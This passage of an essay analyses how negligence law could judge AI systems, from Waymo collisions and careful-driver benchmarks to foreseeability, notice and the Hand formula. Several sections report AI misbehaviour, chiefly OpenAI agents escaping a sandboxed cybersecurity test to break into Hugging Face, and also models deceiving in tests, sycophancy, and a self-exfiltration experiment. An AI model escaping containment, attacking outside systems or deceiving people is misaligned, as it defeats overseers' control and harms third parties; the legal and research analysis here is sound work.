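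Engineers have taken the idea furthest in driving, where they have specified how quickly a careful driver reacts and how hard that driver brakes.

### Preventable and unpreventable collisions

UN Regulation 157 sets requirements for automated lane keeping systems, which steer a car and control its speed within a lane on motorways and similar roads. Such a system must not cause a collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. To separate preventable collisions from unpreventable ones, an annex describes a simulated driver who is meant to be competent and careful. When another car cuts in from the next lane, the simulation has these steps:

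1. The danger begins when the other car has strayed more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane.
2. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise it.
3. Another 0.75 seconds pass before the driver's car starts to slow down.
4. The braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 metres per second squared.

If this driver would have avoided the other car, the collision was preventable. If not, the regulation does not count it against the system.

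Take a car travelling at 60 km/h when another cuts in ahead of it at 40 km/h and holds that speed. The gap between them shrinks by 5.6 metres every second. It shrinks by 6.4 metres before the simulated driver starts braking, by 2.9 metres while the braking builds up, and by 0.7 metres under full braking, after which both cars are doing 40 km/h. The driver therefore needs a gap of about 10 metres. For any closing speed v above 2.3 metres per second, the gap needed in metres is roughly

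1.75v − 0.46 + (v − 2.28)²/15.2

If the other car cuts in 11 metres ahead, a collision is preventable. If it cuts in 8 metres ahead, the simulated driver hits it with a closing speed of about 18 km/h, so the regulation excuses an automated system that does the same. Because the standard is based on a human driver, it can excuse a collision that the system could have avoided because its sensors and brakes can respond in much less than 1.15 seconds.

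The regulation took effect in 2021 for speeds up to 60 km/h, and an amendment in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a similar standard but gives no reaction time or braking force. It requires ministers to write safety principles under which authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as human drivers who are "careful and competent", a phrase that comes from the British offence of careless driving. In 2025 the government planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027, with pilot services from spring 2026.

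### Waymo's reference driver

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has built its own simulated drivers. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2022), Scanlon, Kusano and two other Waymo researchers criticised fixed reaction times like those in the UN regulation. How quickly people react depends on the situation, for example on how fast an approaching car grows in their view, and they brake harder when the danger is more urgent. It is also often unclear when to start measuring the reaction time.

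Their alternative is a reference driver called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". Its response time varies with the situation, and engineers can fit it to records of real crashes and near-crashes. NIEON is never drunk, tired or distracted, and Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that no human driver is always that attentive.

Waymo compared its car with NIEON, a model of an attentive driver, using reconstructions of fatal crashes that had happened over ten years in Chandler, Arizona. In simulation, the Waymo car took the place of one of the drivers. In 16 cases another road user did something unexpected and the Waymo car had to brake or swerve urgently. It prevented 12 of those collisions, and NIEON prevented 10. The Waymo car reduced the risk of serious injury by 93 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for NIEON. A difference of two crashes in 16 is weak evidence that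 the Waymo car prevents more collisions than an attentive person would, and it comes from the company's own simulations.

Scanlon and colleagues designed the comparison to measure only collision avoidance, the emergency braking or steering once a conflict has begun. It leaves out conflict avoidance, such as keeping a safe distance or slowing down where parked cars block the view. NIEON therefore inherits everything the Waymo car did before the conflict, including its speed, so the comparison cannot show that a careful driver would have approached more slowly. A similar test of the health chatbot would let a nurse take over just before the final reply, with no chance to have asked about recent surgery earlier in the conversation.

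In June 2026 Waymo (2026) introduced a successor called ReD (Reference Driver). Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026) set out the research behind it in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*. Active inference is a neuroscience theory that people constantly predict what will happen next and act to bring about the outcomes they prefer. Waymo describes ReD as a benchmark for a "careful, competent human driver", wording much like the British Act's, but adds that the benchmark is for collision avoidance. If Waymo means by collision avoidance what Scanlon and colleagues meant, ReD also leaves out much of what makes a driver careful.

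### The collision in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., a Waymo car with nobody inside struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), from the US National Transportation Safety Board, gives the preliminary facts. The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned into a side street, where five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth vehicle, passed between it and the large SUV in front, and crossed quickly into the Waymo car's path. The car was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) in a 25 mph school zone. She fell, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries.

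According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 before it hit her, while a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit her at about 14. Because the energy of an impact rises with the square of the speed, a car at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy it has at 14.

Waymo cites only "our peer-reviewed model" for the human driver's figure, without naming the model or giving its inputs. The NTSB confirms the 17 mph but gives no speed at impact, so the other two figures come only from Waymo.

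Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, objects to the comparison. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, he argues that it measures only the reaction to a child who has already appeared. He says a careful driver would have adjusted to the risk before that, and that a child emerging from behind a vehicle is an ordinary event when parents are dropping off their children. Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) also reports his suggestion that such a driver might have taken another route. In the same article, Missy Cummings, a former federal safety adviser, called on Waymo to release its video, partly to show what the girl was doing before she emerged.

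Some of the evidence favors the car. It was travelling well under the speed limit, and the girl crossed away from a crosswalk and a crossing guard, according to the police account in the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*. But a 15 mph zone had ended only about 40 feet (12 metres) before the point of impact.

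Waymo's figures allow a rough estimate of how much the earlier speed mattered. Steady braking over a given distance takes a fixed amount off the square of the speed. For the Waymo car that amount was at least 17² − 6² = 253, so the car would have stopped before reaching her from any speed below √253, or 15.9 mph. If it had still been keeping to 15 mph, it would probably not have touched her. For the attentive human the amount is 17² − 14² = 93, so that driver would have had to be going slower than √93, or 9.6 mph, to stop in time.

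Both limits are too low, because a slower car also covers less ground before its brakes start to work. If the human takes one second to react and brakes at 0.7 g, the limit rises to nearly 14 mph. These estimates assume that the girl would have appeared at the same distance from the car and that the driver would have braked equally hard. On those assumptions, an attentive person driving past the queue at 13 mph would have stopped in time. Under the careful-driver standard, whether the collision was excusable therefore depends mostly on whether a careful driver would have slowed down by about 4 mph on seeing the queue, which we can't learn from a reference driver that copies the Waymo car's speed.

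The American road safety regulator, NHTSA, is also asking whether the Waymo car that struck a child showed appropriate caution so close to a school at drop-off time. In its opening notice, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby, and says that investigators will examine how Waymo intends its cars to behave in and around school zones. The notice gives no conclusion, and the NTSB had not determined the probable cause when it released its preliminary account on 3 March.

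### Single events and injury rates

The Santa Monica collision was the second time a Waymo car had made contact with a child, according to federal records cited in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. Two collisions are too few to give a reliable rate, but across all its driving Waymo reports about 81 per cent fewer crashes with any injury than its benchmark for human drivers, and about 90 per cent fewer with a serious one. Someone who judges the system by its average may therefore regard the collision as one of the few injuries that still happen under a much safer way of driving.

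The average human driver is a low standard. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* points out that the average includes people who are drunk, texting or still learning to drive. Koopman argues that the public will accept the comparison with a careful human only if it is made crash by crash.

In *Reasonable AI*, the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis (2025) argues that reasonable people set too low a standard for tasks at which AI should do better, and that many fields have too few algorithms to compare with one another. Diamantis would therefore call an algorithm negligent if it causes injury more often than all actors, human and AI together, who do the same kind of thing.

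An invented example with two driving systems shows the effect. Each period covers a billion miles of driving.

| | Miles (millions) | Injuries | Injuries per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Early period** | | | |
| Human drivers | 900 | 900 | 1.00 |
| System A | 80 | 40 | 0.50 |
| System B | 20 | 18 | 0.90 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 958 | 0.96 |
| **Later period** | | | |
| Human drivers | 400 | 400 | 1.00 |
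| System A | 500 | 250 | 0.50 |
| System B | 100 | 90 | 0.90 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 740 | 0.74 |

In the early period, system B injures people slightly less often than all drivers, human and automated, combined, so it is not negligent. Later it is negligent, although its driving has not changed, because system A has taken over so many miles from people that the combined injury rate has fallen below system B's. Diamantis counts this rising standard as an advantage. Another advantage is that firms gain a reason to release every algorithm that makes the public safer and no others.

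Including system B's own miles in the combined rate never changes the result, because the combined rate always lies between B's rate and the rate for everyone else. B can exceed it only by doing worse than everyone else put together. Chance is a bigger problem. With only 18 injuries, B's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.4 per million miles, so the early finding that B was not negligent means little. The standard also keeps getting stricter as driving gets safer, with no natural end point. If two systems eventually did all the driving, one with 0.10 injuries per million miles and the other with 0.12, the second would be negligent despite being eight times as safe as the human drivers in the table.

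A system that performs well on average can still make errors that no careful person would make. *The 5 Most Concerning Incidents Involving Waymo Vehicles* (Hawkins, 2026) describes a car in San Antonio that, in April 2026, detected water on the road and recognised that it might be too deep, but slowed down and drove in anyway, with nobody on board. Waymo cars also entered closed construction zones on freeways at least 13 times within five weeks.

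Other Waymo cars drove past school buses that had stopped with their lights flashing. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 NHTSA opened a review of a recall covering 2,895 vehicles. Hawkins says most of the incidents seem to have happened after Waymo had supposedly finished installing a fix. Based on the available data, Koopman thinks the cars are perhaps ten times worse than human drivers around school buses.

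A system can be safer than people on average but much more dangerous in some places. Suppose a system drives 99 million miles on ordinary roads and causes 40 injuries, then drives one million miles near schools and causes ten. If people cause one injury per million miles in both places, the system is twice as safe as they are overall but ten times as dangerous near schools. Under Diamantis's rule, if all driving counts as one activity, none of the ten injuries near schools would count as negligent. A system with a poor average would count as negligent even when a child ran out so late that no driver could have stopped.

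Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer* describes a compromise proposed in June 2026 by an American group founded by people who had lost relatives in traffic crashes. Before full commercial release, automated vehicles would have to be at least ten times safer than human drivers on average, and no less safe than them in any single operating environment. The system in the example would fail both requirements. But someone has to decide what counts as one environment. "Near schools" may be too broad if the trouble arises only when cars are queuing at drop-off time. Narrower categories contain fewer crashes, and a category that described the Santa Monica collision exactly would contain only that crash.

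People who favor judging a system by its crash rate can fairly reply that courts may delay a system that would save many lives if they punish every error a person would have avoided and give no credit for the crashes that only a machine would have avoided. That is a good reason to use crash rates when deciding whether to allow a system on the road, but a weaker reason to deny that a particular injury was avoidable. A driver with a clean 20-year record is still negligent if she runs a red light while reading a message, and the pedestrian she hits doesn't have to prove that the driver is worse than average.

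### When the careful person uses the model

Any human benchmark, for rates or single events, needs people to compare the system with. In 2026 the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that such people may be hard to find. Suppose nearly all competent doctors use the same model to diagnose an illness, and it misdiagnoses a patient. Comparing the model's error rate with the profession's would then automatically clear the model of fault, he argued, because most of the profession's errors would be the model's own.

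Suppose doctors rely on the model for 9,500 of 10,000 diagnoses and get 5 per cent of them wrong, while doctors who work without it get 3 per cent of the other 500 wrong. The profession's overall error rate is then 4.9 per cent. Against that benchmark, the model is worse by a tenth of a percentage point, which no realistic study could detect, and once every doctor uses the model the difference disappears. The doctors working without it may also have made fewer errors because their cases were easier.

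Ramakrishnan's other difficulty concerns general-purpose models. In one example, an assistant that runs a smart home malfunctions and burns the house down. In another, a programming agent asked to build a replacement for TikTok publishes a site containing illegal pornographic material it generated. Ramakrishnan sees no natural group of people whose error rates could serve as the baseline for either, and thinks a baseline drawn from other AI systems would be just as arbitrary. Ramakrishnan concludes that courts should ask whether the developer behaved reasonably, not whether the model did.

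Defenders of the human standard can answer the circularity problem by not using current practice as the benchmark. The standard of the careful person has never been defined simply by what most practitioners do. A tester could give the harmed user's message to 20 experienced nurses who work without AI, mixed in with messages about harmless complaints so that they don't know which one led to an injury. If 19 of them send this user to hospital, the chatbot made an error that careful people usually avoid, however many clinics have since adopted the same model. NIEON similarly represents an attentive driver rather than the drivers actually on the road.

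This kind of benchmark is useful only for a limited time. Nurses who have relied on a model for years may become worse at working without it. And if models become much better than any unaided nurse, a model will pass the comparison even if it makes errors that patients could reasonably expect a product to avoid. Some legal scholars would then hold people to the standard of the safer machine.

The problem of general-purpose models is easier to solve for single events than for rates. We don't need to know how often human housekeepers start fires to see that a careful housekeeper would not leave an empty pan on a lit stove. Likewise, a careful programmer would look at the pictures before publishing the site. But this method stops working when no ordinary precaution would have caught the error. If the agent's replacement for TikTok leaked its users' passwords through an obscure flaw, a court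 would have to imagine a careful person building the whole site alone and decide how much time to allow for the work.

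## What the developer could have foreseen

A careful nurse would have sent the user with the swollen leg to hospital, but the chatbot's developer never saw that user's message. It had chosen a model, written the instructions and released the product months earlier. In a negligence claim, a court has to judge those decisions by what a reasonable developer could have known when making them.

### The level of description

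Lawyers call a harm foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's place would have seen that a harm of this kind could happen, even if it was unlikely. For example, a driver passing a school can foresee hitting a child who runs into the road, though on most trips no child will. The test matters at two points in a claim. A developer does not breach its duty by ignoring a danger that no reasonable developer would have thought of. And even a careless developer does not have to pay for a harm quite unlike the one whose risk made its conduct careless.

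The main difficulty is how to describe the harm. All of these descriptions fit the invented case:

- A learned system did something unexpected, and somebody got hurt.
- A health chatbot gave bad medical advice.
- A health chatbot told someone in an emergency to stay at home.
- A health chatbot told a user with a swollen leg and breathlessness to rest and wait.
- This chatbot wrote this exact sentence to this user.

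Whether a developer could have foreseen a harm depends on how specifically the harm is described. Any developer could have foreseen it in broad terms, but nobody could have foreseen every detail. If each side may pick its own description, the user's lawyers will pick a broad one to argue that the harm was foreseeable, and the developer's lawyers will pick a detailed one to argue that it wasn't.

Rane uses an American case, *United Novelty Co. v. Daniels* (1949), to explain how courts treat foreseeable harm that happens in an unforeseeable way. A young man was cleaning a company's coin-operated machines with gasoline in a room with a lit gas heater. A rat ran out of one machine with gasoline on its fur, caught fire at the heater and ran back inside, and the machine exploded. Although nobody could have foreseen the burning rat, the court held the company liable because an explosion was the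 kind of accident to expect from gasoline near a flame. If the rat had bitten the young man instead, the danger of fire would not have made the bite foreseeable.

The same reasoning points to the third description of the chatbot's error. Releasing a health chatbot without checking how it handles emergencies is dangerous because the chatbot may lead someone who needs a hospital to stay home, and that is what happened. The particular symptoms and the wording of the reply, like the rat, are details the developer didn't need to foresee.

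Rane's conclusion is closer to the first description. She argues that if people know a type of model behaves erratically, then erratic behaviour is itself a foreseeable risk, and developers should release such a model only with reasonable precautions, if at all. That is a good reason for caution, but as a legal test it would make every harm from a learned system foreseeable. "Erratic behaviour" is also too vague for a developer to know what to test. A better description would be "telling people in an emergency to stay at home", which the developer could have checked for by sending the chatbot a few hundred emergency messages and reading the replies.

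### Unpredictable outputs in predictable classes

Some scholars think the foreseeability test does not work for learned systems. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that the manufacturer of a machine that keeps learning "is in principle not capable of predicting the future machine behaviour". *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) quotes this passage and cites several legal scholars who see a similar problem.

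Technical evidence supports the claim that developers cannot always foresee how a learned system will fail. Nobody can check such a system by reading through its rules, and good test scores can hide differences in behavior. One hundred versions of BERT scored almost alike on a standard test but differed widely on less familiar sentences. Training can also change behavior unrelated to its subject. A version of GPT-4.1 that researchers fine-tuned on insecure code contradicted itself on high-stakes questions that had nothing to do with code. The first person to train a model this way might have expected it to write insecure programs, but could hardly have expected those contradictions.

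In a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan discusses, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that some failures come from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent". A negligence claim over such a failure would fail because a court could not name any reasonable precaution that the developer had left out. Weil therefore favours strict liability.

But a developer can foresee a kind of failure without being able to predict each instance. An insurer doesn't know which houses will burn down next year, but can estimate how many will. Likewise, the chatbot's wording depends on random draws, but its failure rate is much steadier. If all 40,000 conversations a year resembled the harmed user's, the 6 per cent failure rate would mean 2,400 unsafe answers a year. Most conversations won't describe an emergency, but if one in 100 does, there would still be 24 a year, or two a month.

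Much rarer failures also become close to certain at this scale. With a failure rate of one in 10,000, the chance of at least one failure in 40,000 conversations is 98 per cent. The developer should expect about four such failures a year, even though a user would call one a freak accident. The developer can't know which users will be affected, but the legal test does not require it to.

Ramakrishnan answers Weil differently, arguing that releasing a model despite a substantial remaining risk can itself be careless. He cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He also cites an English judge's remark that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all. He thinks a developer who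 pleaded that it could not reduce the danger would invite punitive damages, which courts add to compensation to punish outrageous conduct.

Ramakrishnan looked for cases in which an AI developer defended a claim over its model's dangerous behaviour by arguing that nobody could have predicted it, and found none. Developers have instead argued that they took reasonable precautions. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, for example, OpenAI said that it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly before release, including for effects on users' mental health. This defence makes it hard for a developer to deny that the kind of harm was foreseeable, because companies seldom test for dangers they have not thought of.

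These replies cover most of the harms a health chatbot might cause. They don't cover a new kind of failure in a model that nobody had reason to think dangerous. In that case, Weil is right that a negligence rule would leave the injured person without compensation. But a developer can call a failure unforeseeable only for a limited time. Once researchers have published the effect of training on insecure code, the next developer who does it can't claim that the effect was unforeseeable.

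### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

A developer may also say that it tested for unsafe advice and found none. That result is weaker evidence than it seems, because a product may receive thousands of times as many messages as the developer tested.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to estimate what a small test misses. A message that gets a safe reply on the first try may still have a small chance of getting an unsafe one. Those chances vary between messages in a regular enough way to predict the worst cases:

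1. Collect 100 to 1,000 test messages of the kind that users will send.
2. Measure the probability p that each message produces the bad behaviour, either by drawing many replies or by calculating the probability of one particular reply from the model's token probabilities.
3. Turn each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to them: ln(share of messages scoring above ψ) = aψ + b.
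5. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of messages expected in use, and turn the resulting score back into a probability. This is the forecast for the worst of the n messages.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. The largest values from many distributions follow one of three patterns, and Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern.

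Suppose the chatbot's developer tests 1,000 messages. The worst one in 100 fail at least 0.1 per cent of the time, and the single worst fails 1 per cent of the time. Between those two points, −ln p falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. On the fitted line, it loses another third of its value with each further tenfold increase in messages. The worst of 10,000 messages should therefore fail about 4.6 per cent of the time, and the worst of 40,000 about 9 per cent.

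If the same line also describes the less risky messages, a developer who samples one reply to each of 1,000 messages has a 93 per cent chance of seeing no failures. Yet over a year of 40,000 conversations, the chatbot would give about three unsafe replies on average, with a 93 per cent chance of at least one.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on several Claude models that Anthropic has since replaced, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances. From at most 1,000 test requests, they forecast how risky the riskiest of up to 90,000 requests would be. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time and too low 34 per cent of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, were too low 72 per cent of the time. Forecasts of the chance of at least one harmful reply across all the requests, made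 from 1,000 test requests, were wrong by a factor of about 20 on average.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence. In a smaller, more realistic experiment, the researchers counted any reply that contained a key term from the instructions. They predicted whether the riskiest request would succeed on more than half of its attempts, and were right 75 per cent of the time.

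A developer can use forecasts this rough to tell that some failures will happen, but not to estimate reliably how many. The forecasts also depend on future messages resembling the test messages. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when users change their behaviour, and their largest simulated deployments had at most about 1,000 times as many queries as the tests. The tester also has to name the bad behaviour at the start, so the method can show that a known kind of failure will occur at scale but cannot reveal a kind that nobody has thought of.

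A developer can no longer argue that unsafe advice was unforeseeable just because a small test found none. Whether it should have forecast that advice depends on what reasonable care requires and on the cost, since generating hundreds of replies to every message is expensive.

### What counts as notice

Notice is information that gives someone, such as a developer, reason to know of a danger. In Rane's account of the hayrick case, the neighbour had repeatedly warned the farmer about the fire hazard, and the farmer said he would chance it. Courts also consider constructive knowledge, meaning what the defendant ought to have known.

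| Source of notice | What it can prove | Common weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own tests | It knew of the failure and roughly how often it happened | The tests may have used an earlier version or different messages |
| A system card, the document in which a model's maker publishes test results | Companies that build products on the model could have known too | The warning may be as broad as "may make medical errors" |
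| Users' complaints | The failure was happening in real use | People who receive bad advice may not realise it |
| Earlier incidents, including other companies' | This kind of harm is more than a theory | The model or its use may have been different |
| Warnings from staff, researchers or officials | The date from which the developer knew | The warning may be vague or mistaken |

Ramakrishnan thinks a model's past behaviour should count as notice of how it may behave in future, as a person's does. In *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), New York's highest court upheld a claim that an investment bank had failed to supervise an employee who defrauded an outsider. The court emphasised that the bank knew or should have known from the employee's earlier behaviour that he was a special risk. Researchers have seen advanced models deceive people in test environments, so Ramakrishnan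 considers fraud by a released model readily foreseeable.

A lawsuit can also put developers on notice of a danger before its claims are proven. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight American states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026 over alleged harms, including dangerous medical advice. The states say whistleblowers had indicated that the company should know of such dangers. The eight complaints share long identical passages, so they are not eight independent pieces of evidence. But after that date, no developer of a health chatbot could plausibly claim that nobody had thought of the danger.

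### The Florida State University shooting

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. Vandana Joshi, whose husband was one of them, sued OpenAI in May 2026. She alleges in *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) that the gunman, a student, planned the attack with help from ChatGPT. OpenAI denied wrongdoing (Fortune, 2026). A survivor filed another suit in August (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*).

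OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the shooting. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. This argument concerns the unpredictability of a user, whereas Ramakrishnan looked for one about the unpredictability of a model and did not find it.

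Joshi's allegations concern what OpenAI could have known before release and during the student's conversations with ChatGPT. She alleges that before release, OpenAI had identified dangers in its product and played them down, and that in 2024 it received internal warnings that GPT-4o was sycophantic and manipulative. News From The States quotes the related claim that ChatGPT's replies were "the foreseeable result of a system" designed to keep users engaged. Joshi also alleges that the conversations, taken together, would have led "any thinking human" to conclude that the student was about to hurt people, and that the system should have alerted a person.

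OpenAI describes the harm very narrowly, as this student's plan, and so does not answer the allegation that some users would predictably seek help with violence. But that broader allegation is not enough for Joshi to win either, because knowing that a few among hundreds of millions of users are dangerous doesn't identify any of them. Her allegation about the conversations is more specific. If the danger was as plain as she says, a system that checked conversations might have detected it without also reporting many hunters and crime writers.

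The dates also limit what can count as notice. Joshi said in a statement, "It's happened before", but the suits against OpenAI that Ramakrishnan cites, over suicides and killings, date from August 2025 or later. OpenAI began withdrawing its sycophantic update to GPT-4o on 28 April 2025, 11 days after the shooting. Neither the suits nor the withdrawal could have given the company notice in time. The alleged warnings of 2024 could have, if Joshi proves them, but a court would still have to decide whether a warning about flattery and manipulation counts as notice that the system might help with a shooting. Florida's attorney general similarly alleges in the state's own suit that the company suppressed internal safety warnings (Fischer, Associated Press, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*).

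The court may decide the case on First Amendment grounds rather than on what OpenAI could have foreseen. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports on a dispute over whether the amendment protects the company.

### What the model itself could predict

If no employee read the student's conversations, only the software had processed the evidence in them. Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts in such cases examine the AI system's "predictive processing", meaning roughly its capacity to predict outcomes, as a substitute for foresight. Courts would then trace responsibility back to the people who built and used the system, without treating the system itself as a person.

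This could help in the case of the health chatbot. Suppose an expert gives the chatbot's model the user's message and the harmful reply, and asks whether the reply could endanger the user. If the model flags the reply as dangerous on 95 per cent of tries, and rarely flags good replies, one more request to the model could have produced a warning. The developer could have discovered this before release by running the same check on test conversations. A developer can also ask a model to list ways a health chatbot might hurt people, which widens the range of dangers a reasonable developer should think of.

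However, the model based its prediction on the user's message, which did not exist when the developer released the product. The prediction is therefore evidence that a check on outgoing replies would have worked, but not that the developer knew this user was in danger. The expert must also use a model from the time of the injury, since a newer one may have been trained on news reports about the case.

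The proposal could also reward weak models. If a court treated a model's poor predictions as proof that the harm was unforeseeable, a developer would be legally safer with a model that predicts nothing. Evans and colleagues rejected a similar loophole for systems whose beliefs are conveniently false. Joshi's lawyers avoid it by pleading that either ChatGPT failed to connect the evidence or OpenAI never properly designed it to detect the threat. A court can refuse to accept poor predictions as a defence and still use good ones as evidence against a developer.

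### The July 2026 break-in

The question of foreseeability also arises when there is no dangerous user. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their closed environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. KQED reports that they exploited a previously unknown software flaw in the process. The evaluator METR investigated independently and found that about 700 agents had joined the attack.

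Officials have gone further than these findings. Fifteen states hold that the model operated without adequate safeguards, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California opened an investigation in September, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a POLITICO report. California sued on 16 November. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*.

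The unknown flaw resembles the burning rat, because OpenAI could hardly have foreseen that exact route. The kind of harm was easier to foresee. Ramakrishnan notes that a Californian statute on advanced AI already counts a cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight among the catastrophic risks that developers must plan for. In 2025 Jones and colleagues had tested whether Claude would choose to move its weights or important information elsewhere. Neither closely matches this case, since the statute concerns catastrophes and the Claude experiment used multiple-choice questions. The design of OpenAI's own test is better evidence, because a company that sets agents a hacking task in a closed environment has presumably thought about what they might do outside it. California may find it harder to prove that the safeguards fell short of reasonable care.

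The Iowa Attorney General (2026) described the escape and the intrusion in a letter to OpenAI dated 4 August, sent on behalf of a group of states. After that, OpenAI could not claim to be unaware of the danger, so any later break-in would be easier to call foreseeable.

### The incentive not to look

A developer may prefer not to learn about a danger if that knowledge would help claimants. Ramakrishnan considers this one of the most serious problems with liability for AI. A company that tests its model can cite the tests as proof of care, but the results may also help a claimant prove that the model causes harm and that the company knew, which can lead to punitive damages. Makers of cars and chemicals face the same temptation, but regulators can require them to test and report. Ramakrishnan finds no comparable regime for AI, although the public depends on AI companies to discover risks that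 few outsiders have the access or expertise to study.

Courts ask what a reasonable developer would have known, so a developer that releases a health chatbot without testing it on any emergencies cannot rely on its own ignorance. This objective standard is only a partial answer, because it is hard to prove what the missing test would have shown. The proof is easier for learned systems than for drugs and chemicals, since an expert can run the missing test years later if the developer kept the model. But a developer that preferred not to know might delete its old versions.

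Strict liability would remove the need to prove what the developer knew, but Ramakrishnan doubts it would solve the problem. Evidence of bad conduct would still raise punitive damages and awards for pain and suffering. Evidence that the model can cause harm would also cost the company more, because a claimant who proved causation would no longer have to prove fault.

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislators could instead penalize silence. A developer that loses a case would pay extra damages if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or had not hired competent independent investigators. After a catastrophe, the directors and officers of a company that had hired no such investigators would be personally liable. These penalties would discourage ignorance, but a developer would still face them only if it injured someone, got caught and lost in court. He therefore concludes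 that the law must also require developers to investigate risks before harm occurs, and give independent people the power to check that they do.

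## What reasonable care required

The claimant must prove breach, a failure to take reasonable care, as well as foreseeability. A developer who could foresee unsafe advice may still have taken reasonable care, just as most drivers drive carefully even though all of them can foresee accidents.

### Careful models and careless developers

Ramakrishnan accepts that it is sometimes plausible to call a model negligent, but he thinks courts should decide the developer's liability by judging the developer's conduct, not the model's. Scholars who disagree with him want to extend vicarious liability, the rule that makes employers pay for wrongs their employees commit at work, to developers and their models. A court would then have to decide whether the model had been negligent before it could hold the developer liable.

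Ramakrishnan imagines a user who asks a model whether a type of mushroom is edible. The model says yes, and the user eats one and becomes very ill. If the model made the answer up, a court might find it negligent, like a professional who invents facts for a client. But suppose the model looked the mushroom up in a database that its developer had attached, and the database was wrong. The court would have to ask whether the model should have distrusted its developer. If it had no reason to, the model was careful, and under vicarious liability the developer would owe nothing. Ramakrishnan calls that result absurd, because a developer who carelessly supplied a bad database is at fault however sensibly the model used it.

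Vicarious liability could also distort a developer's choice of safeguards. If a model can help with cyberattacks, the developer could train it to refuse suspicious requests, or let it answer them but check every user's identity. Even if identity checks prevented more misuse, the developer would have a reason to prefer the training, because it would make a court less likely to find the model negligent.

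A developer can also take every reasonable precaution and still release a chatbot that occasionally gives advice no nurse would give.

Ramakrishnan concedes that vicarious liability has one real advantage. If a developer's carelessness leads its sales agent to defraud a customer, the customer may have no claim in negligence, because the law rarely imposes a duty to protect strangers from purely financial loss. He compares the developer to a famous stock trader whose escaped parrot seems to give share tips. The trader owes nothing to people who lose money by following the tips, and existing law treats the two cases alike. He would fill this gap by giving developers a duty to take care not to release agents that do what would be a crime or intentional wrong if a person did it. The user with the blood clot doesn't need this duty, because negligence law already covers bodily injury.

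### The Hand formula

The best-known test of reasonable care comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). In January 1944 a tug's crew adjusted the lines that held a row of barges in New York harbour. One barge broke loose, hit a tanker and sank with its cargo. The man who looked after the barge had been ashore for 21 hours. Judge Learned Hand held that its owner should have had someone aboard during working hours, and reasoned that a person fails to take due care if

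B < P × L

where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. If a precaution only reduces the risk, P is the amount by which the probability falls.

One possible precaution for the health chatbot was to delete the instruction to keep answers short, which cut the failure rate from 6 to 1 per cent in the invented test. If all 40,000 conversations a year resemble the harmed user's, that prevents 2,000 unsafe answers a year. If one unsafe answer in 100 leads to an injury, and an injury costs $500,000 on average, it also prevents 20 injuries a year, which would have cost $10 million.

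Longer answers add $1 million a year to the cost of running the service. They also lead 3,000 more people to make unnecessary hospital visits, which adds $4.5 million at $1,500 a visit. The developer doesn't pay for those visits, but they are still a cost of the precaution. The total burden is $5.5 million, well below $10 million, so leaving the instruction in place was a breach.

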